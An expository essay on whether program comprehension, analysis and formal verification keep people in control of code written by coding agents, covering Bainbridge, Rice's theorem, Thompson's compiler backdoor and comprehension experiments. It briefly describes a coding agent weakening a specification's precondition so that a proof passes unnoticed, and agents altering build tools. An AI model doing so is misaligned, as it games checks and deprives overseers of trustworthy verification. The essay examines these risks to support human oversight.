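# Whether comprehension and verification tools keep humans in control of complex software

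## What control over software means and which tools are meant to provide it

People control a piece of software when they decide what it should do, can find out whether it does it, and can change or stop it in time. Several branches of computer science are meant to help them do this. Researchers in program comprehension study how people understand code that someone else wrote, and build tools to help. Program analysis automatically examines code for faults. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must do. These fields developed when people wrote nearly all code by hand, so somebody had once understood most of the code in most programs. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code through tools with little human input, have changed that. They now produce much of the new code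 at the companies that build them, and some software acts without anyone approving each step. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether the tools still keep people in control.

### Three tests of control

The definition contains three tests, and a person can pass one and fail another. For example, a homeowner sets her central heating to 19 degrees from six in the morning and to stay off after eleven at night, so she has decided what the software should do. A faulty update then starts the boiler at three every morning, but the display shows only the schedule she entered, not when the boiler runs. She could switch the boiler off at any time, but she doesn't learn of the fault until the gas bill arrives two months later. If the display did show when the boiler ran, but the installer had locked the settings with a code, she would see the fault and be unable to do anything about it until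 she reached him.

Comprehension is a person's ability to explain and predict what a program does and to change it correctly without help. Control, as defined here, does not require comprehension. The owner has never seen the controller's code, but she would pass all three tests of control if she had an accurate display and a working switch. Most of the dispute is about the practical question of whether people can keep control of large and changing software without comprehending it.

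Philosophers developed a related account during the debate on autonomous weapons, where states and campaigners had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if either had been different. Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it was given but would have labelled any husky in snow a wolf. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, and to understand that others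 may hold them answerable for it.

Tracking corresponds roughly to deciding what the software should do and, because the authors want its responsiveness to be demonstrable, checking whether it does it. They set no separate condition about stopping a system in time, because they think people can exercise control earlier, by choosing how to build the system and where to let it operate. They insist that presence alone is not enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls next to nothing. In one of their military cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' concern, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody in the chain satisfies the tracing condition. An engineer who approves an agent's code because it passed tests she has not read is in much the same position as those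 commanders.

### From intention to behaviour

Several translations lie between what a person wants and what a machine does. A homeowner, for example, wants to be warm in the morning and to waste no gas. A specification states precisely what a program must do or must never do, such as never running the boiler between eleven and six. Source code is text in a programming language that is supposed to carry out the specification. A compiler, itself a program, turns the source code into instructions the machine can execute. What happens in the house also depends on the sensor, the clock and the pipes.

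Each step can fail even if the others succeed. The boiler rule fails to match the owner's intention on a night cold enough to burst the pipes, even if the code implements it correctly. Even a correct program can leave the house cold if somebody hung the temperature sensor above a radiator.

Comprehension aids help a person work out the purpose of software from its source code. They take in code, often with its history and documentation, and return search results, a diagram of which parts call which, or an AI-generated explanation in ordinary language. The person must judge whether the explanation is true of the code, which is difficult because someone who needs the explanation usually can't tell at a glance whether it is right.

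Static analysis examines a program without running it. It checks source or compiled code for a class of faults, such as reading past the end of a list, and returns warnings with their locations. A person has to sort out the false alarms, which are warnings about faults that cannot occur, and decide how far to trust an absence of warnings. An absence of warnings is strong evidence that the code has no such faults if the analysis is sound, meaning that it misses no violation of the property it checks, within its stated assumptions. Many everyday tools are not sound.

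Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and reports whether each result matches the expected one. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and reports the ones that make it fail, usually by crashing. Both methods show how the program actually behaves, but only on the inputs tried. People must still judge whether the expected results are right and whether the inputs resemble the ones that matter.

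Formal verification uses a proof to show that a program, or a model of one, meets a specification. A proof checker, a small program whose core is called the kernel in the proof systems Lean and Rocq, accepts or rejects the proof. Such proofs usually rest on invariants, which are conditions that must hold at a given point every time the program runs. For example, the pilot flame must be lit whenever the gas valve opens. The checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof, which is a large part of the method's appeal when the author is an AI system. A person must still judge whether the specification captures what people want and whether the trusted base is reliable. The trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving: the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the model of the environment.

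Organisations also use code review, in which a person or a program reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. A reviewer who knows the purpose of the change may notice that the specification is wrong. None of the automatic tools can determine whether the specification matches what people intended, because that intention exists only in their heads until someone writes it down.

Writing the specification matters more than it used to. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes "spec-driven development", in which coding agents derive plans, code and tests from a specification and check their results against it. This gives the people who write specifications real influence over the software. But if an agent misreads a sentence of the specification, the code and the tests can share the misreading, so that every test passes even though the code is wrong.

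### How much of the new code AI writes

The human reader's position has changed quickly, according to the companies' own figures. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure about the company's own product covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because its attribution has gaps.

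The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a reasonable measure for questions of control, because a reviewer has to read each line or decide not to. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now examines proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Anthropic also quotes one employee on the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A single remark proves little, but it describes a person who is failing the second test.

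The share of new code that Google says is written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The company says that human developers review the generated code. The share is also self-reported, and outsiders cannot check it. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had stopped using the figure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes him calling it "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

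Pichai prefers to point to results. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that in the first four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer. It adds that these figures do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last. The figures are also hard to read as evidence of control. Engineers reverse a change when somebody notices that it did harm, so reversals can fall because the code is better or because people notice less of the harm.

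In January, Fortune (2026) reported lower shares of AI-written code elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had put the share at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce had given a similar figure. A study in *Science*, which did not rely on companies' own accounts, found that AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub. Those numbers are already old for this field. The kind of software being built is also changing. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, wrote that the conversation had moved from whether a company could build an agent to how it could manage thousands of them.

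### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that this sort of supervision goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers had automated much of the normal operation of process plants and aircraft, leaving human operators to watch and to take over when something failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gives people the hardest part of the job while eroding the skill they need to do it.

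Her reasoning begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection with little support. The most important is taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for some years may now perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

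Knowledge of the process suffers in the same way, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often and acquire it properly only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Operators also need a current picture of the plant. Those who ran a process manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

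Monitoring the computer is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task." Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The computer also makes decisions faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so he cannot check in real time that it follows its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard he should use.

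She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

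Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and on examples from industry, and not all of it applies equally to software. Unlike a running chemical plant, a proposed code change stays the same while someone examines it, so a reviewer can spend an afternoon on it, run it, and ask for another version. The half-hour limit on attention therefore applies mainly to people who watch running systems, including coding agents as they work. Her points about knowledge apply more directly to software. Most of today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing and repairing it, much as her monitors had learned by running the plant, and it is not obvious how their successors will learn. Experiments can measure how much coding agents weaken understanding in practice.

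### Two answers

Some researchers conclude that people can keep control by stating requirements and checking that the software meets them, instead of reading its code. In *When Code Becomes Abundant*, Kohl and Carro (2026) want software engineering to centre on expressing intent, setting the architecture within which AI systems generate code, and continuously verifying the results. They expect executable tests to become the main basis for trusting generated code, because inspection alone is not enough. Compilers offer a precedent, since most programmers stopped reading machine instructions once they had good compilers, and few would say they lost control of their programs as a result. A checked proof also removes the need to rely on the author's competence and honesty for the property proved, which reading the code cannot do. Someone who states what the boiler must never do and gets a machine-checked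 answer may well have more control over it than someone who has read ten thousand lines of code and thinks they look right.

The opposing view is that people who approve software without understanding it control it in name only. Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*. They distinguish access, the ability to produce software with AI, from control, the capacity to inspect, evaluate, integrate, maintain and govern it. AI, they argue, widens access but may leave control with fewer people. They draw on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that a programmer's main contribution is a mental model of why the system is the way it is. Their evidence is a single expert panel, held in Oregon in April 2026, so the paper is more useful for laying out positions than for testing them. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a compiler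 translates a language with fixed rules, while an agent working from ordinary prose has to guess what the prose left out. To write a good specification, someone must foresee how the program could go wrong. A proof that the code follows its specification would not catch a flaw in the specification itself, such as a rule that lets pipes freeze.

The two camps agree on much. Feng and colleagues also expect expertise to shift towards specifying intent, and Kohl and Carro warn of systems that a team can reproduce but cannot explain. In Kohl and Carro's hypothetical case, an AI system regenerates a financial firm's risk modules every week, the firm loses $50 million, and the prompts, constraints and human overrides behind the failed version are gone. The camps disagree about how much someone must know about the code to write the right specification, notice when it is wrong, and repair the program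 when a check fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition does not settle this. A person "in the position to understand" a system might already understand it, or might need good tools and a month to do so, which is too long if a fault does its damage in an hour.

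## Theory: what analysis and proof can and cannot establish

People's ability to direct software they have not read depends partly on what comprehension and verification tools could do even if they worked perfectly. Mathematicians had worked out some of what such tools can and cannot do before most of them existed.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. In the usual proof, we assume that such an algorithm exists and build a program that applies it to the program's own text, then does the opposite of the answer. The program loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops at once if the answer is "runs forever", so the algorithm is wrong in both cases.

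Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem is about properties of what a program does, rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, a text search can find out whether a program contains an "if" statement, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever runs the boiler at night.

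To see why, suppose a tool could answer the boiler question for every program. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w, discards M's output, and then turns the boiler on at the next three in the morning. The new program reaches the boiler command only if M finishes on w, so a correct answer about the boiler is also a correct answer about whether M finishes. Since M and w could be anything, the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour.

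The theorem rules out a single tool that is right about every program, but it does not rule out a proof about any particular program. Turing himself wrote one, which *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates to 1948. A tool that must answer yes or no about every program will sometimes be wrong, but its designer can choose which kind of error it makes. An automatic analyser can be sound, meaning that it misses no faults, if it warns whenever it cannot exclude one, though it will then raise false alarms. A tester who reports only the failures she has seen avoids false alarms but misses faults on the inputs she never tried.

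Interval analysis can raise false alarms because it records only the lowest and highest value each variable might have. Suppose x lies in [0, 10], and the program computes y = x − x and then divides 100 by y + 1. To subtract one interval from another, the analyser takes the smallest possible result, 0 − 10, and the largest, 10 − 0, so it estimates y as [−10, 10]. That puts y + 1 in [−9, 11], which includes 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is false, because y is always 0 and y + 1 is always 1. The analyser misses this because it doesn't record that both x's are the same number.

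An analyser that also tracks relations between variables would avoid this alarm, but it would need more time and memory, and by Rice's theorem it would still raise false alarms on other programs. The simpler method can still prove that a division is safe. If the program had divided by x + 1, the analyser would have computed [1, 11] and given no warning, which would have proved that no x in the range causes a division by zero.

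### A proof about a money transfer

Formal verification gives up on one method for all programs and looks for a proof about the program at hand. Take a bank's transfer routine, which moves an amount n from account a to account b:

```
x = balance[a]
y = balance[b]
balance[a] = x - n
balance[b] = y + n
```

The specification's precondition, which must hold before the routine runs, is that no balance is negative and n lies between 0 and the balance of a. Its postcondition, which must hold afterwards, is that the total of all balances is unchanged and no balance is negative.

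The proof looks easy. Let R be the sum of all accounts other than a and b. Before the transfer, the total is R + x + y. The routine leaves x − n in a and y + n in b, so the total afterwards is R + (x − n) + (y + n), which equals R + x + y. Neither new balance is negative, because n is at most x and both y and n are non-negative.

A tired reviewer might well approve this, but a proof checker would reject it. The proof relies on a still holding x − n after the routine has written to b, which is true only if a and b are different accounts, and nothing in the precondition requires that. Here is what happens with n = 30:

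| Step | a holds 100, b holds 50 | a and b are the same account, holding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read both balances | x = 100, y = 50 | x = 100, y = 100 |
| Write x − 30 to a | a holds 70 | the account holds 70 |
| Write y + 30 to b | b holds 80 | the account holds 130 |
| Total | 150 before, 150 after | 100 before, 130 after |

A customer gains 30 each time she transfers 30 to herself. The proof succeeds if the bank adds to the precondition that accounts a and b must differ. All code that calls the routine must then ensure that they do, and the proof offers no protection against a call that violates this condition. The bank could instead change the code to read the balance of b after writing to a, which makes a transfer to oneself harmless. Both repairs lead to a valid proof, so a person has to choose between them.

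The repaired routine meets its specification, but anyone can still use it to transfer all the money in any account to their own. The specification doesn't restrict who may call the routine, so no proof that the code meets it will expose the problem. The specification also doesn't require money to move. A routine that does nothing would meet it, because the total would stay unchanged and every balance would stay at zero or above.

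De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that because what people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal, and no proof can cover it. A 2021 post on the blog Computational Complexity observed that what mathematicians want to prove is usually clear, while it is difficult even to state carefully what one wants to prove about a program.

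### Finding a proof and checking one

The transfer proof fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of lines, and AI systems now write some very long ones. A person can rely on such a proof without reading it because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker compares each step with its rule, so its work usually grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof means choosing the steps. If a proof needs fifty steps and has ten options for each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, while checking a correct one takes fifty comparisons. The search may also never end, because the program may not meet its specification.

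It therefore matters little who searches for the proof. Anyone relying on the result must trust the checker. Experts can examine the checker line by line, and many other people use it for their own proofs, but auditors have still found faults in checkers.

She also has to read what the proof establishes, which means the specification, the definitions it relies on and any assumptions the author added. An author who assumed that a and b are always different accounts, when they can be the same, could "prove" the faulty transfer correct. For the transfer, she has a few lines to read.

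An engineer can know from a checked proof that a total in a program never changes without understanding why. She then cannot predict which edits to the code would break the guarantee.

### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

De Millo and colleagues thought that an unread proof was worthless. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem as other mathematicians examine and use it. The author explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, which increases confidence in it. A written proof alone settles little. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and it was eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged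 proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third proof eventually supported the Americans.

Program verifications, they argued, get no such treatment, because they are long, shallow and dull. Nobody runs into a friend's office with one, so people can only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith" or not at all. A machine that produced verifications would not help much. They imagined a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and returns hours later to a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". He still does not know within what limits the program will work, or what it will do beyond them.

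Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he had learned from the paper why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. According to Computational Complexity, funding for verification research fell and people discouraged students from entering the field.

The historical examples work against the paper's conclusion. Kempe's mistake is the kind of error a proof checker is designed to catch, provided that someone first writes the argument out formally. Mathematicians relied on colleagues to find bad steps because no machine could, and a checker is more reliable than a seminar on the narrow question of whether each step follows. The logician Jon Barwise made a similar reply later in the dispute, suggesting in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that automated checking might weed out faulty proofs. He added that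 programmers can make verification simpler by planning for it, and that in his limited experience such proofs rarely needed great mathematical ingenuity.

The paper also wrongly predicted that no system large and flexible enough for real work could be verified. Researchers have since verified seL4, an operating system kernel. Still, *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019), which looks back on the paper, quotes the computer scientist Harry Lewis as saying that engineers widely used verification for hardware designs but rarely for large software. Leslie Lamport's assessment of the paper seems fair. In a comment on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he says it contained excellent observations but presented a false choice between engineers who ignore verification altogether and its most naive enthusiasts.

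De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that agreement between a program and its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. When something fails, programmers change the program to fit the specification or the specification to fit the program. The repair to the transfer did this on a small scale, by narrowing the precondition until the proof succeeded. Excluding transfers to oneself was reasonable, but a precondition of n = 0 would also have produced a valid proof, for a routine that could never move any money. This matters more now than it did in 1979 because a coding agent with permission to edit both the code and the specification can make a proof succeed in the same way, and a person who looks only at the checker's result won't notice.

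They also doubted that proofs could keep up with change. The payroll of the French national railway, their extreme example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and they thought the specifications of real systems changed daily or even hourly. They saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by one line. Rerunning the checker takes little effort, but if the old proof no longer works, someone has to find a new one, which in 1979 took an expert months. Because the objection is about the effort of finding new proofs, it weakens as machines get better at finding them.

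### The objection that proofs are about models

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that De Millo and colleagues were right to reject verification but for the wrong reason, because they had confused formal proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish. He distinguished between algorithms, which are logical structures, and programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. In his view, people can prove theorems about algorithms, but they can know what a machine will do only from experience, and so never with certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

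His target was a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. In a letter about Barwise's article, the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the article had dropped the words "in any given environment" from its quotation of Hoare. Those words make the claim conditional, so that the consequences follow if the compiler, the hardware and everything else behave as described.

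Verification researchers replied angrily. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* denied that anyone in the field was trying to provide an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is tiny, and that refusing to reason across it would make physics impossible too. McCarthy accepted that machines can fail but thought this was rarely why programs did not meet their specifications.

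These replies refute the conclusion that verification is pointless, just as engineers can usefully calculate the load on a bridge without being certain about the steel. But the replies focus on the hardware, which is the part of the model most likely to be right. The transfer proof's guarantee can fail even on a perfect machine. Suppose an account holds 100, and two transfers of 30 to different recipients run at the same moment. Both read 100, both write 70, and each recipient gains 30, so the bank has created 30 out of nothing. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the proof assumes that nothing else changes the balances while the routine runs, which is false in this bank.

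Barwise likewise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which includes the surroundings and the people who use it. He noted that many faults in released software occur because nobody anticipated some situation the program would meet or some use people would make of it, rather than because of programming errors. To prove anything about the whole system, one would need a mathematical model of the user's beliefs, wishes and physical abilities, and he thought modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had made the more general point that every model leaves things out. As Ladkin presents his view, a model is useful because it ignores some details to bring out the regularities in others. A better model still omits details, though different ones.

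The sensible response to Fetzer's objection is to prove what one can and test the assumptions. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the objection is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what was left to test in a kernel with every function verified. Klein's team tests code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations that the proof does not cover. They also test how fast the kernel runs and how it works with other software. They test verified code as well, to check that its specification describes the interface they intended.

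Testing cannot replace the proof either, because software that works in one situation may fail in a similar one. After driving a car around the block, a driver can predict fairly well how it will climb a hill. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A tester is unlikely to try 26 leaves, but a proof covers every number of leaves, provided that the model includes leaves.

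### The objection that the compiler may be corrupt

Even a perfect proof about source code establishes little about what a machine will do if the machine runs something else. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how that could happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He started from the fact that the compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so engineers use the existing compiler to compile the next version.

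A compiler's executable, the version that the machine runs, can contain information that its source code no longer does. Suppose engineers want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. They write 11 into the source once and compile it. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the executable already contains the number and passes it on to each new version.

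Thompson used the same mechanism for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result. He compiled this version once, then deleted both changes from the source. The source of both programs was now clean, yet every new compiler built from it would contain the attack. He concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects people from untrusted code, and that the same trick would be even harder to detect in a processor's microcode.

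This is a serious failure of the second test of control for anyone who relies on verified source code. The bank could prove its transfer routine correct, have an honest expert read every line, and still run a program that pays Thompson.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a way to detect the attack, based on an idea others had sketched briefly online. In the simplest case, an engineer needs the suspect compiler, the source code its makers say they built it from, and a second compiler from elsewhere. The second compiler can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it does not contain the same attack.

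She first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result will differ from the suspect file because two compilers translate the same text differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. She then uses this result to compile the same source again. Programs that behave identically should produce identical output from identical input, so the new file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it does, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. A hidden attack would show up as a difference, because the clean source does not contain it and the second compiler is not expected to add it.

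Wheeler backed the method with a formal proof and tried it on four compilers, including a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. The method assumes that the second compiler and the computers involved do not share the attack, and that the suspect compiler produces the same output every time. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a timestamp in the file. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code.

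Diverse double-compiling answers most of Thompson's objection well. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might be more important than trusting any statement about it. With this technique, an engineer can check a suspect compiler without trusting its makers. She has to believe only that two separate suppliers have not planted the same attack. The remaining gap is the hardware, because a corrupted processor could subvert both compilers.

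### Conditions for control

None of this theory requires a person to read the code or the proof. But to decide what the software should do, someone who knows what people want from it has to understand the specification, ask what is missing, and approve every later change, even one that only narrows a precondition. The form of the specification matters. Barwise warned that errors often enter when someone translates an English description into logical notation, and he wanted people to start with a clear statement in ordinary mathematical language. A bank manager shown the sentence "anyone may transfer money from any account" could have objected to it, but she would probably not have noticed that a formula lacked a condition on the caller.

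People can find out whether the software does what they decided only if whoever wrote the program could not have tampered with the proof checker or the tools that turn source code into a running program. This condition is harder to meet with coding agents than it was with most human programmers, because an agent may have permission to change the build tools as well as the code. People also need a list of the proof's assumptions and someone responsible for testing them, because a proof that assumes transfers run one at a time cannot show that two have begun to run at once.

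A proof about software does not give anyone a way to stop it in time. Rice's theorem rules out a method that predicts for every program whether it will ever create money, but it does not rule out a simple check that adds up the balances after each transfer and halts the program if the total has changed. This check would have caught both the transfer to oneself and the two simultaneous transfers. It helps only if it runs before the harm becomes irreversible, which for a bank means before the money leaves for another bank.

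People are tempted to remove runtime checks once they have a proof. De Millo and colleagues called the result the "Titanic effect", in which a failure is worse the more firmly designers believe that the system cannot fail. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had made no special provision for handling runtime errors because verified programs should not have any. One example does not show that the effect is general, but the designers' reasoning was wrong, because a proof rules out only the errors that its model covers, and runtime checks are most useful for catching the others.

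## Experiments on whether people understand code and specifications

Someone who relies on a proof still has to understand the specification, and someone has to repair the program when a check fails. Researchers have tested how well people do these tasks by giving them code or specifications and marking their answers. In some experiments, researchers assign the tools at random, so a clear difference in the results is probably due to the tool. But the sessions last only an hour or two, and the programs are small.

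### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half worked with a coding agent, which edited their files directly, summarised what it had done and let them accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot based on the same model, GPT-4.1. The chatbot could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves. The experiment compares two kinds of AI help and has no group that worked without AI.

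The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow. After handing in the game, each student answered up to twelve questions about their own code. They could not see the code, except for short extracts in some questions. An AI model wrote the questions from templates, and the researchers checked samples for errors and for differences between the groups. The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. All the students had only the chatbot for this second task.

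Agent users finished the original game faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored much lower on comprehension. The difference had a Cohen's d above 0.8. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The four kinds of question gave very different results:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct | Cohen's d |
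|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own programs, even though their game logic averaged only about 125 lines. But this question mostly measures memory. A student who typed a loop will remember it, and one who has forgotten which of two equivalent loops she used may still know what it does. The third question is better evidence that agent users understood less, because explaining what code is for is part of comprehension. The groups scored about the same on the last question, which comes closest to testing another part of comprehension, predicting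 what code will do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code.

The two groups also did about equally well at extending their games, so the finished extensions alone would not have revealed any harm from the agent. The researchers' statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out. Agent users began with better programs, which raised their performance on the second task by about 18 percentage points, but their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because students were randomly assigned a tool but not a level of comprehension, and those who understood the code better may have differed in other ways.

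Students who at least once accepted the agent's changes just by typing their next request averaged 62% on comprehension, while those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. Some of this difference reflects earlier skill, since the file-by-file group had also done better on a web programming quiz before the task. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but the first group had only six students and the second only seven. Even the file-by-file group scored lower on average than the chatbot users, which is a problem for anyone who expects reviewing code to replace the understanding people used to get from writing it.

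How students wrote their requests also mattered. Those who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%, while those who restated them in programming terms averaged 74%. Six students who asked the agent to explain the project had the lowest average, 64%, although the paper's text ranks the students who pasted lowest. The six may have asked because they were already confused.

The students knew that they understood less. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings correlated with the test scores. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and took little effort. One student rarely reviewed the changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

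### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how people acquire skills that carry over to other programs, which is different from understanding their own program. They gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

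The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (Cohen's d = 0.74). That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the gap as 17% and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but it did help people finish. Four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it completed both.

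The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked developers to find and diagnose faults. Developers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the other group, and many of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that dealing with more errors explains the gap. Bainbridge had argued that operators learn a process properly only through practice and feedback, and here the assistant removed much of the feedback. Debugging is also the skill that supervisors of coding agents need most, because an agent's code usually needs human attention only when something is wrong with it.

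Developers who used the assistant differed greatly among themselves. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them by how they had worked:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
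| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers who had no assistant, and they were faster than every group except the four who handed everything to the assistant. The developers chose their own way of working, and those who were more curious or more able might have scored well with any method, so this result doesn't show that anyone can keep their understanding by asking better questions. Two people are also too few to support a claim about the best method.

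More than half of the participants had written code for at least seven years, so Anthropic's description of them as "mostly junior" seems wrong. Those without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experience did not obviously protect people when the material was new to them, though the groups are very small when divided this way. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone would remember a month later. The developers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, and they had no further use for Trio.

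In a pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants asked to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a valid comparison. If an employer adapted Bainbridge's advice about manual control and asked engineers to work without AI for part of each week to maintain their skills, some would probably use it anyway.

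### Whether explanations help

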